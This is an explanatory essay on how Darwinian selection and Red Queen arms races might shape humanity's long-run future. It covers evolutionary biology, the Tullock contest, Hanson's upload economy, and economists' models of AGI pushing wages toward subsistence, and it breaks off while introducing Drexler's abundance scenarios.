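# Red Queen Races and Darwinian Competition in the Long-Run Future of Humanity

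## Natural selection, the Red Queen and the argument in outline

Some economists, philosophers and futurists have argued that competition could lead humanity to a long-run future that almost nobody would want. The competitors might be human minds copied into computers, artificial intelligence systems, firms, states, or civilisations spreading through space. Those that multiply fastest or defend their position best will make up most of the later population, whether or not they live well or care about anything that people care about now. Other writers expected the same technologies to bring abundance. Supporters of the two views argued in the 1990s on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, and the disagreement has continued in papers and blogs.

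The pessimists took much of their vocabulary and a fair amount of their confidence from evolutionary biology. How well the biology supports that confidence depends on what natural selection requires and what biologists mean by the "Red Queen".

### What selection requires

Darwin described organisms struggling for existence in a finite and risky environment. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stripped the idea down to three conditions:

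- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Different rates of spread: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. "Fitness" here means how well a variant spreads and persists compared with its rivals in some environment, so calling a variant fit does not praise it.

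Genes are not on the list. Lewontin pointed out that offspring could resemble their parents because of culture as easily as because of Mendelian genetics, and that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Firms differ in their practices, and they reproduce when they open branches or when staff leave to set up similar firms. If a mind ran as software, its owner could copy all of it, including its habits and goals. Ordinary software already undergoes a similar process. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how streaming and social media companies keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users longest and drop the rest.

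One of Lewontin's examples was a test-tube experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Faster-copying mutants took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original type. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, so we should be careful about calling a type "the fittest" without specifying the environment.

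Lewontin also stated that selection does not require scarcity. Suppose one strain of bacteria divides every hour and another every two hours, in more broth than either can use. If each strain starts with one cell, after ten hours there are 1,024 cells of the fast strain and 32 of the slow one. The slow strain has lost nothing to the fast one, but its share of the cells has fallen from half to 3 per cent. In the same way, a way of life could shrink to a tiny share of the population even as more people than ever lived it, and it is debatable whether that would be a loss.

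Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement that if the conditions hold, the population changes. The summary is too general to predict how fast or in what direction. Lewontin complained that biologists had accepted selection among populations, species and communities with almost no direct evidence for it, and anyone who extends the idea to firms or civilisations needs to provide such evidence too. Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles crowd out normal ones inside the cell, but a mould that has only the abnormal kind dies, so both kinds persist. Similarly, an office politician may thrive inside a firm while harming it.

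### The Red Queen in biology

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, published the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973. The paper appeared in a journal he had founded, after *Nature* and several others had rejected it (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as hard as she can just to stay in the same place.

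Van Valen started from fossils. He used the geological lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, and plotted how many lineages of each kind survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale the lines came out roughly straight, which implies a constant rate of extinction. If lineages die out at a rate δ per million years, a starting number N₀ falls after t million years to

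N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

and half of them are gone after (ln 2)/δ. At a rate of 0.1, to take a round figure, half of any set of species disappears in about seven million years, and it makes no difference whether they are newcomers or have already lasted fifty million.

That is odd, because if adaptation does any good, the weak lineages should go early and the survivors should become safer. Van Valen's explanation, which Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) reconstructs in detail, was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are adapting too. When a predator gets faster, its prey is worse off even if the climate stays the same. Species in the same zone also draw on a limited supply, so one's gain is roughly the others' loss. Van Valen's later paper *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* identified the supply as energy and added that the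 game has no final payoff, because new competitors replace the losers. Each species therefore faces surroundings that get worse at a steady average rate, and its own improvement only offsets the decline. Van Valen thought the weak lineages were not weeded out early because shocks came in many kinds, and surviving one kind gave little protection against the next.

The fossil law has held up poorly. In a July 2026 preprint, *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues analyzed a large compendium of marine fossils and found that older genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones. They attribute this to survivorship bias, which Van Valen had argued against: some genera are tougher from the start, and each crisis removes more of the fragile ones. A model with a single fitted parameter, representing luck, reproduced the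 survival fractions with a correlation of 0.95, and letting genera grow tougher with age barely improved the fit.

Other fossils show different patterns. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that age had no effect on insects' extinction risk in the calm periods before and after the end-Permian crisis, but that older lineages were at higher risk during it. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, doubts that young species are generally more at risk, and adds that the Red Queen hypothesis would be compatible with that pattern anyway, since young species tend to have small ranges. He may be right, but if the hypothesis fits the fossils whether or not young species are more at risk, the fossils give it little support.

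The mechanism has held up much better than the law. Biologists now often use "Red Queen" for coevolution in which one species adapts, another counters, and both must keep evolving while their average relative fitness stays the same, as *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes. Solé cites the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that infects it, whose observed history fits the prediction that a host type does worse as it becomes common. Biologists still disagree about how much of evolution works this way. Supporters of the rival "Court Jester" view think unpredictable changes in the physical world, such as climate shifts, matter most. Solé guesses that the Red Queen dominates over short periods and a mixture of causes over long ones. *Getting somewhere with the Red Queen* (Strotz, Simões and colleagues, 2018) calls the hypothesis both familiar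 and murky, which seems fair because the name covers both a claim about extinction rates and a claim about arms races.

The futurists needed only the idea of an arms race, which *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen 1993) had already extended beyond fossils with the example of a forest. Each tree that grows taller catches more light, so its neighbours grow taller too. The trees end up with the same light on average but much more wood to maintain. In this general sense, a Red Queen race is competition in which each party must keep improving just to hold its place, because its rivals improve too.

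### How the idea entered futurism

In August 1997 Geoff Smith asked whether it was paranoid to think that the universe would only become more Darwinian after the "singularity", when some forecasts expect greater-than-human intelligence to transform the world. Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Galaxy brain problem*, answered that it might depend on the pay-offs. He asked whether Darwinian competition is more efficient than alternatives such as agents cooperating and passing on what they have learned, and whether the Red Queen hypothesis holds, so that whoever stops developing becomes "obsolete and raw materials".

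The last two words go well beyond Van Valen. An outdated species dies out, but an outdated agent in Sandberg's message is also made of matter that others could use, so standing still might be dangerous even for an agent that wants to survive but wants nothing its rivals have. Sandberg was still fairly hopeful. Species compete only where they share a niche, and he expected new niches to open in virtual worlds if not in the physical one, perhaps with resources designed to grow faster than anyone used them.

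Six months later, in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, Eugene Leitl (1998) explained the phrase "Red Queen equilibrium" to a correspondent, Doug Bailey. Everybody runs like mad to remain in place, Leitl wrote, because "a major part of the fitness function are the other guys". The others are changing while you are, and the feedback pushes everyone into what he called a hyperactive regime. This is a decent short account of coevolution. Leitl also thought that Darwinian systems tend to fill every habitat they can reach, which for advanced technology would mean rebuilding matter on a global scale. But he did not treat disaster as settled, and he told Bailey to prove it when Bailey wrote of inevitability.

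### What a race costs

Economists have a simple model of wasteful rivalry, the Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. Several equal rivals compete for one prize worth 100. Each chooses how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain

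100x/(x + Y) − x.

It does best to stop where one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which is where 100Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Equal rivals all end up spending the same, so with n of them Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = 100(n − 1)/n².

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain for each, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
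| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend nine-tenths of it. If the prize is worth 100, two rivals spend 25 each and have an even chance of winning, just as they would if they each spent 1. But if only one of them cut its spending to 1, it would win only one time in 26. So both keep spending, though both would welcome a treaty to spend less.

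The model leaves out a great deal. All spending in it is wasted, whereas firms that compete to sell cheaper telephones benefit their customers. The prize is fixed, though inventors sometimes enlarge theirs by competing. The rivals are equals who meet once and cannot bargain, while real competitors who expect to meet again sometimes hold back. Winning brings no advantage in a following round, but in evolution the prize is usually offspring, which compete in the next round. The rivals also calculate what to spend, whereas selection works without calculation by removing those whose spending happened to be wrong.

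### Three processes that need separating

The contest is a race for relative position. Writers on Darwinian futures often conflate such races with two other processes, the fall of income to subsistence and the change of values by selection, but each of the three can happen without the others.

A race for position wastes effort, but it doesn't have to make anyone poor, and rich agents can keep racing for a very long time. If the two rivals above start with 1,000 each and spend 25 each on the contest, the winner ends with 1,075 and the loser with 975.

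In a Malthusian condition, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, population grows until income per head falls to what people need to survive and reproduce. This can happen even if everyone is identical and no one is trying to outdo anyone else. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the long-run case for expecting this condition to return. If there is any limit to the wealth that people can extract from fixed resources, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then bring it down again, ending the prosperity of the industrial era. The argument works only if population keeps growing once people have a choice about it.

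Selection can change values without waste or poverty. Among agents who have more than enough, those who want many descendants and pass that wish on will come to outnumber those who do not, just as the fast bacteria did in the surplus broth. No individual's values have to change. Similarly, in the model that Tikhonov and colleagues built, each fossil genus keeps the toughness it began with, and the surviving pool gets tougher because the fragile genera die out. Assadi concludes that once competition has altered what the decision-makers value, a later chance to stop competing comes too late, because the people who then choose the future will choose it by the altered values.

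These processes can reinforce each other. Selection for large families would restore the population growth that the Malthusian argument depends on, and agents living at subsistence have little to spare for anything that doesn't help them compete. But evidence for one process is not evidence for the others. Showing that arms races waste money, for example, doesn't show that anyone will starve or that love of music will die out.

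### Farming as a future nobody chose

Three terms recur in the debate. An *upload* is a working computer model of a particular human brain, which its owner could copy like other software. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked out what an economy of uploads might look like, later called them *ems*. A *singleton*, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is a world order with a single decision-making power, of any form, at the highest level. Such a power could in principle stop a race.

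The third term, *evolutionary future*, is Assadi's. It means a future in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world must end up persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have made of it if they had been able to steer, though the result could still be good. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen if it lies within the range the dominant parties would have bargained over. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, does not make a future evolutionary either.

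Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming, a comparison futurists have long made. In June 1997 Hal Finney wrote that competition would push people to run their uploaded brains as fast as they could, although life would be worse in most ways for a very fast brain. Robin Hanson (1997) replied in *Re: advantages of uploading* that something similar had happened with farming. He argued that it brought worse food and harder labour than nomadic herding, but was "a vastly larger economic niche", and that most people alive descend from those who filled it.

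Assadi tells the story with foragers instead of herders. Farmers got more food from the same amount of land, so they could support more people. When growing populations led to fights over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Nobody was able to decide for the whole species whether to farm. Assadi claims only that this is a plausible reading of the evidence on how farming spread.

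Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were worse off. Researchers in the 1980s linked the shift to farming with shorter adults and more signs of bone disease, and most later studies have confirmed this, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. The likely causes include a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and settled living that exposed people to more infections. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining stature in 14 separate analyses from several continents. There is also some evidence for Hanson's "harder labour". *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, those who farm more have less sedentary leisure, although activity levels vary a good deal among farmers.

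The pattern has many exceptions. In some places average height rose slightly before it fell, and in others, including some that took up wet-rice farming, it held steady or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* accepts the general link between farming, a population boom and poorer health, but reports that foragers and farmers in many regions differed much less than the classic studies suggested. Height is also only a rough guide to how well people lived, and we can't know whether Neolithic farmers would have chosen to return to foraging.

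The damage did not last for ever. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Farming societies eventually led to industrial ones, whose members are far richer than any forager. So the example is fairly good evidence that a practice can take over the world because it feeds more people, even where it leaves them in worse health for a long time. It does not show that such a change stays bad. To show that, the futurist has to argue that next time the new way of life would be permanent, perhaps because technology will have stopped advancing and nothing will displace it.

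### The argument in four premises

Set out plainly, the case for expecting an evolutionary future runs as follows:

1. Future agents will vary and copy themselves.
2. Resources will be scarce relative to growth.
3. The traits that win will differ from those people value.
4. Nothing will stop the process.

Someone who gives each of these four separate claims a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 24 per cent chance.

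The claim about varying and copying is close to Lewontin's conditions, but it leaves some requirements unstated. Perfect copies of one mind do not vary, so variation has to come from different originals, editing or error. Winning traits must also keep winning long enough to spread. Assadi suggests that technology has lately moved too fast for this, since a practice that succeeds at one level of technology has no time to spread worldwide before the next level arrives. If technical change slowed down, winning traits would again have time to spread.

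Selection happens without scarcity, as in the bacteria example, but the slower-growing variants then only shrink as a share of the total. When resources run short, they can disappear entirely, and Sandberg's worry about becoming raw material starts to apply.

Farming offers a single, mixed precedent for whether the traits that win will differ from the traits people value. People also value many traits that help them compete, such as intelligence, health and the ability to keep a promise. The pessimist's argument works only if winning traits differ from valued ones in important and lasting ways.

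Unlike the other claims, the claim that nothing will stop the process fails if even one obstacle works. Assadi names three possible obstacles: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a defensive advantage large enough that those who decline to compete can keep what they have.

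## Minds that can be copied and wages that fall to subsistence

Bostrom notes in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, average about nine children per woman. Even at that birth rate, a population grows by only about 5 per cent a year, and the fastest-growing economies of recent decades have grown faster than that. So anyone who expects a Malthusian condition to return has to explain why population would grow much faster than any human population has. The best-known explanation is that minds may become software, which anyone with the hardware could copy.

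### Hanson's argument

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggests that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face, in which case computers could match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. This was Hanson's impression after nine years in artificial intelligence, and he admitted that many colleagues disagreed. Uploading would avoid this problem. It requires a good model of the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, and a scan showing how one particular brain connects them, but not a theory of how the whole brain thinks. Hanson compared this with moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided he knows the language it is written in.

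A child takes about two decades to raise and train, but an uploaded copy of a trained adult can start work the day somebody switches it on. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, if someone paid for the hardware.

Hanson thought lenders would pay to copy uploads. In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer is indifferent to having copies of herself. Someone offers to fund a copy, which will start life owing the price of its hardware. She might well agree if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the debt and still find life worth living.

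Suppose, using invented figures, that clients spend 100 million a year on contracts whatever the price, and that 1,000 lawyers share the money equally, earning 100,000 each. One of them is an upload. A copy of her costs 10,000 a year to run and owes another 5,000 a year on its loan, so it can get by on 15,000. If she thinks a life on 15,000 is worth living, she will keep agreeing to be copied until there are 6,667 lawyers and the wage has fallen to that level. Lawyers who won't work for less than 40,000 will leave the trade once there are more than 2,500. This would happen even if the other 999 original lawyers all refused to be copied. In the end, nearly all the lawyers are copies of one woman, and clients get more than six times as much legal work for the same money.

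Hanson pointed out that few of the people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages today, so if values stayed the same, copying would stop while wages were still comfortable. But he expected values to change. As wages fell, only uploads who valued life even when it was hard would keep making copies, and the copies would inherit that attitude far more reliably than children inherit their parents' opinions. Investors would speed up this change by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay.

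Attitudes to death would shift too. Many people would refuse to create a copy that had a small chance of a large success but would probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Others might regard the copy's end as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, and Hanson expected selection to favour people with this view. He also expected uploads to lose the wish for children, since an adult copy could offer most of what a child offers at a fraction of the cost.

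### How fast one lineage takes over

Take 1,000 uploads, each the founder of a lineage. One lineage doubles every month and the other 999 double every year.

| Months | Fast lineage | All 999 others | Fast lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 64 | 1,413 | 4% |
| 9 | 512 | 1,680 | 23% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,998 | 67% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 3,996 | 99.98% |

The fast lineage would probably look like a curiosity after six months, but six months later it makes up two-thirds of the population. The other lineages have kept growing, as the slow bacteria did in the surplus broth, and only their share has fallen.

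The table assumes that someone keeps paying for hardware. After three years the fast lineage would need enough to run 69 billion minds, and it would get it only if the copies earned enough to cover the bill. Hanson therefore expected uploads who made copies simply because they liked having them to be more numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth, and one earns 10 per cent a year on it while the other spends on surplus copies and earns 5 per cent. After fifty years the first lineage is about ten times as rich and can buy about ten times as many copies.

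On this account, selection favours whatever values bring a lineage the most wealth in the long run, including wealth that it spends on training or rest. This limits how grim the outcome would be, because uploads would not become as poor as possible. They would, however, lose what Hanson calls "frills", which is consumption that doesn't pay for itself in long-run productivity. For example, they would keep a holiday that restores a tired worker, but lose a second week that the worker values but that adds nothing to productivity.

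### The theory behind it

Hanson took his general claim about values from Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990). In their model, population responds to economic conditions and parents pass their preferences to their children. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People also save according to the "golden rule", behaving as though the welfare of each later generation counted as much as their own.

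The golden rule of saving, a standard idea in the theory of economic growth, is the saving rate that gives the highest consumption a society can sustain. Saving more gives a society more tools but leaves a smaller share of its output to consume, so the best rate lies between saving nothing and saving everything. If output per head is the square root of capital per head, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, a society that saves a share s of its output settles down to consuming 10s(1 − s) per head. Saving a fifth gives 1.6, saving half gives 2.5, and saving four-fifths gives 1.6 again, so the golden rule in this example is to save half.

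Data on actual saving only partly support the theory. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, while some Asian countries come closer to it. Hanson would presumably reply that modern people are not in equilibrium, because conditions have changed faster than selection can follow. Bostrom argues this directly, saying that if people's wishes matched their reproductive interests, men would queue to donate to sperm banks. But a theory about equilibrium preferences is hard to test on populations that have not reached equilibrium, and this one does not predict when they will.

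*Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) draws on a paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley to predict "a future of very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", that is, of copiers who plan far ahead, avoid large gambles and weigh evidence correctly. A yearly bet that is equally likely to triple the stake or lose it shows why selection favours caution. A lineage that stakes everything each year has a high average return but only one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten years. A lineage that stakes a quarter of its wealth typically grows by about 6 per cent a year. This fits with Hanson's earlier remark about death, since a lineage that spreads its wealth over thousands of copies can be careful as a whole while treating any single copy as expendable.

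### Why growth cannot outrun copying for ever

Bostrom thinks that if uploads reproduced freely, the economy could not keep growing faster than the population, as it has for two centuries. More minds might mean more inventions, but the number of uploads could double in days or less. A government that guaranteed each upload a minimum income would soon be bankrupt.

The doubling time of days looks too short to me as a forecast for working minds, since a stored copy does nothing until it has a machine to run on. Uploads could share machines and each run more slowly, but the total amount of thinking would still depend on how much hardware factories produce. This limits how fast the number of working copies grows but doesn't change where the growth ends, because somebody has a reason to build another machine as long as a copy earns more than its machine costs.

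Over very long periods, a population that keeps doubling at a fixed rate will outgrow its resources. Bostrom notes that even if colonists set out in all directions at the speed of light, the resources they controlled would grow only as a power of time. After t years they could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years, and its volume grows as t³. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, that volume grows a thousandfold. Over the same period, a population that doubles once a century grows by a factor of 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, which leaves each member with about a trillionth of a trillionth of the original share. To keep the share constant, the population could double only about once every 900 years. A lineage that doubled monthly would use up the thousandfold gain in ten months.

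Better technology could produce more from each unit of matter, but probably not without limit. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, calculated that 1 per cent annual productivity growth sustained for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, a figure far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

So a population cannot keep growing exponentially, and at some point its growth must nearly stop. The calculation does not show what would stop it, which could be poverty, a law, or a general preference for fewer copies, if selection did not erode that preference. Even with the light-speed limit, a population that doubles once a century would not run short of space for thousands of years. The fall in wages that Hanson describes could come sooner, because it depends on how many workers compete for jobs and how cheaply investors can make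 more of them.

### The world of *The Age of Em*

Hanson spent much of the next two decades working out the details, which he published in 2016 as *The Age of Em*. He assumed that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI and applied textbook economics, with some physics and sociology, to the society that would follow. In this scenario, most ems are copies of perhaps a few hundred people who make the most productive workers. They run at many speeds, typically around a thousand times faster than a human brain, and spend most of their waking time working for wages near subsistence. Some exist for only a few hours to do one task and then end or retire. The economy doubles every month or so, and the era might last only a year or two by the calendar, though a typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more. Ordinary humans have retired and live on what they own.

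The detail makes it much clearer what the 1994 argument would mean in practice, but it adds no evidence for the argument's assumptions, and a long series of specific claims is less likely to be true as a whole than any one of them is. Hanson maintains that such poverty would be nothing like slavery and that ems could have pleasant surroundings without pain or hunger. Whether their lives would be worth living is a separate question from whether wages would fall.

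### Could copiers agree to stop?

In the lawyer example, clients pay 100 million in total however many lawyers there are, so each new copy only adds to the profession's costs. The lawyers would all gain from agreeing to stop at 1,000. But at a wage of 100,000, anyone who cheated by making one more copy would collect 85,000 a year after the copy's expenses. Hanson addressed this in a footnote, where he said his conclusion requires only enough willing copiers that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high.

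That may be too quick, because selection of the kind he describes reduces the number of sellers. If one lineage ends up supplying every contract lawyer, it can limit its own copies and raise its price without colluding with anyone. Hanson expected some copy families to centralise their decisions about copying for this reason. But uploads from other trades would borrow money to learn contract law whenever the wage more than covered the cost of training, so a lineage could keep its price high only where the skill was slow or expensive to learn.

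### Could the law limit copying?

Hanson expected that, without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would allow uploading even if others banned it. Even with them, people might copy minds in secret. He also thought delay would make matters worse, because hardware would get cheaper in the meantime. The first uploads could then multiply and gain experience faster, and would leave latecomers further behind. He preferred taxing uploads and compensating those who lost out.

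In principle, a small group that evades limits on copying could be enough to defeat them. A group that starts at 1 per cent of the population and grows 5 per cent a year faster than everyone else will equal everyone else in number after 94 years. But a secret lineage of millions would need power stations, chips and paying customers, which are much harder to hide than a computer file, so police who failed to prevent the first illegal copy might still stop the lineage from growing that large. A lineage protected by a rival state is a more serious problem.

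In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which Hanson took part, one participant suggested treating all the copies of an original mind as a single "citizen unit", with one set of votes and one basic income to divide among them. Units that copied prudently would stay comfortable. Copies who had grown apart from their unit could leave and found a new one, under a yearly quota tied to economic growth. Copying would then not bankrupt the welfare state, because making more copies would not bring in more welfare.

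Critics in the discussion found two weaknesses. First, prudent units would have to defend their property against units that put everything into competing, and anyone strong enough to guarantee that property for them would in effect be a singleton. Second, nearly all individuals could live in a crowded unit even if almost every unit were comfortable, as would happen if 99 units had one member each and the hundredth had a million.

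### Does it matter that copies think alike?

A thousand copies of one economist will tend to make the same mistakes. Hanson accepted that families of copies could be at a disadvantage in creative trades, but added that sameness would help in others. A client happy with one contract lawyer knows what to expect from her copies, so a family can build a reputation faster than any human firm.

Employers who want variety would hire from more lineages, and Hanson's picture of a few dozen originals filling almost every job would look exaggerated. But variety may not protect wages. A second opinion is worth much more than a copy of the first, but a firm that already has fifty different opinions gains little from a fifty-first, and each of the fifty lineages can also make more copies. Variety would help most where a person's contribution is truly unusual, which is not the case for most people's work.

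### What if designed AI comes first?

Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" assumes that brain uploads arrive before human-level AI. So far AI is ahead, since companies sell designed AI systems that write software and do other work that recently needed people, and nobody has uploaded a human brain. Hanson wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI arrived at a competitive cost, or once people learned to redesign minds, and that many of his conclusions might then no longer apply.

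Hanson's point about speed also applies to AI systems, since a system that can do a job can do it again on another machine. His link between wages and the price of a copy applies too. His argument about values is harder to apply. Hanson's uploads had to agree to each copy, and those who accepted hard lives spread because they agreed more often. The owner of an AI system does not need its consent in the same way, so any selection would favor whatever makes owners and customers want more of it.

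Another difference is that the workers whose wages are in question are now ordinary human beings, who cannot copy themselves. Their numbers would not rise, but they would have to compete with something that could multiply.

### Can human wages fall below subsistence?

Economists have taken up this question in earnest. They usually discuss "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which in this literature means technology that can do every kind of work people do. Barnett's article, which the research group Epoch AI published, argues that AGI could push human wages below what a person needs to stay alive. He starts from a standard formula for output,

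Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

wage = aA Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ.

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls when labour grows and everything else stays the same. If AGI is a perfect substitute for people, switching on a billion AI workers has the same effect as adding a billion people. Barnett leaves the exponents open. Taking 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and holding technology still, gives these results:

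| What grows a thousandfold | Wage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Labour only | 6% of the old wage |
| Labour and capital | 50% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% |

Barnett doubts that the situation in the top row would last, since AI workers could build factories as well as work in them. His long-run case rests on the middle row, where everything grows except land and other natural resources.

In the table, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage, and a doubling of technology would make up for it. But that wage is measured in average goods, and food takes land. With the same figures, the rent on land rises about 500-fold, so the amount of land that a day's wage can rent falls a thousandfold. Barnett imagines a solar system in which computers have bid up the price of land until a person's labour no longer buys enough to eat. How bad things get therefore depends a great deal on whether food could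 be made with very little land, which the formula does not cover.

In the old Malthusian world, wages could not stay below human subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. Barnett points out that AI workers would remove this floor, so wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which might be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. He adds that people would still have useful work to do because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, but that this work might not pay enough to live on.

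He does not regard any of this as settled. Faster invention could raise wages for many years after AGI arrives, laws could protect human workers, and customers might prefer them. His own guess, which is not derived from the formula, is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a gentler conclusion from different assumptions. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. In his model, a computer can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Machines eventually take over all the "bottleneck" work, the work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. People may keep some of the other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. In both kinds of work, no employer will pay a person more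 than it would cost to have a computer do the same job, so that cost caps wages.

The ceiling stays fixed while the economy grows, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo's rough estimate is that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then contribute around one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

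A vanishing share of an enormous total can still be a good wage, and Restrepo argues that average wages would be higher than they were before any automation. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wages. If those wages were higher than the ones outside, the economy could produce more by sending workers there, which contradicts the assumption that a competitive market already arranges production as well as possible. So workers must earn at least as much outside.

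The argument fails if the zone needs anything that AI firms also want. Restrepo acknowledges that his result depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. Once farmland is scarce, people in the zone have to outbid data centres for their fields, and Barnett's argument applies again. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also help to expand supplies of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, which would help workers who own land.

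Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a formal reply to Restrepo, call it a strong assumption that output doubles whenever labour and computing power double, since materials such as rare earths could run short. They also consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares a world without automation to one with full automation, but today's workers would start from a partly automated economy, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Great inequality might also let the owners of AI change the rules so that workers were paid less than their labour was worth. Finally, computing power may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes, which could make the transition slow.

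A fall in labour's share of income need not mean a fall in wages, but some of this literature too readily infers one from the other. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) argues that wages rise while AI complements human workers, then stagnate or collapse as AI capital grows and human labour becomes relatively less important. In Restrepo's model, however, the relative importance of human labour shrinks to nothing and average pay still ends up above its old level. A collapse requires a further assumption, such as a fixed supply of land, or capital moving out of the tools that people use and into machines that work alone.

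Any position in this debate depends partly on whether customers will always want a human being for some things. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for almost any lack of human touch, and asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of superhuman ones. Thompson and colleagues reply that sports spectators pay to watch humans struggle, so a machine that ran faster would be no substitute. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, mentions the "relational sector" as a candidate for what stays scarce. If no amount of computing can replace some kinds of work, Restrepo's ceiling does not apply to them, and their pay could rise as the world got richer. However, athletes are a tiny part of the workforce, and nobody knows how many people such work could support.

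Low wages would not make everyone poor. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so that people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. He later debated the sociologist James Hughes about who would own those shares. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise predict that wages will collapse while most people become far better off through investments and other income. They published it on the website of their company, Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automating work. According to the introduction to *Superintelligence 18*, such optimism is justified only if ordinary humans own some capital, keep others from taking it, and do not multiply too fast.

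## Scenarios of abundance and who would share in them

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler, is the best-known technical account of how abundance could come about. Drexler expected people to build "assemblers", molecular machines that could arrange atoms in almost any stable pattern, including more assemblers. Equipment that copies itself can become very cheap. Drexler thought that a civilization with such equipment could be far larger and wealthier than any before it while doing less harm to the Earth than the industry of the 1980s.

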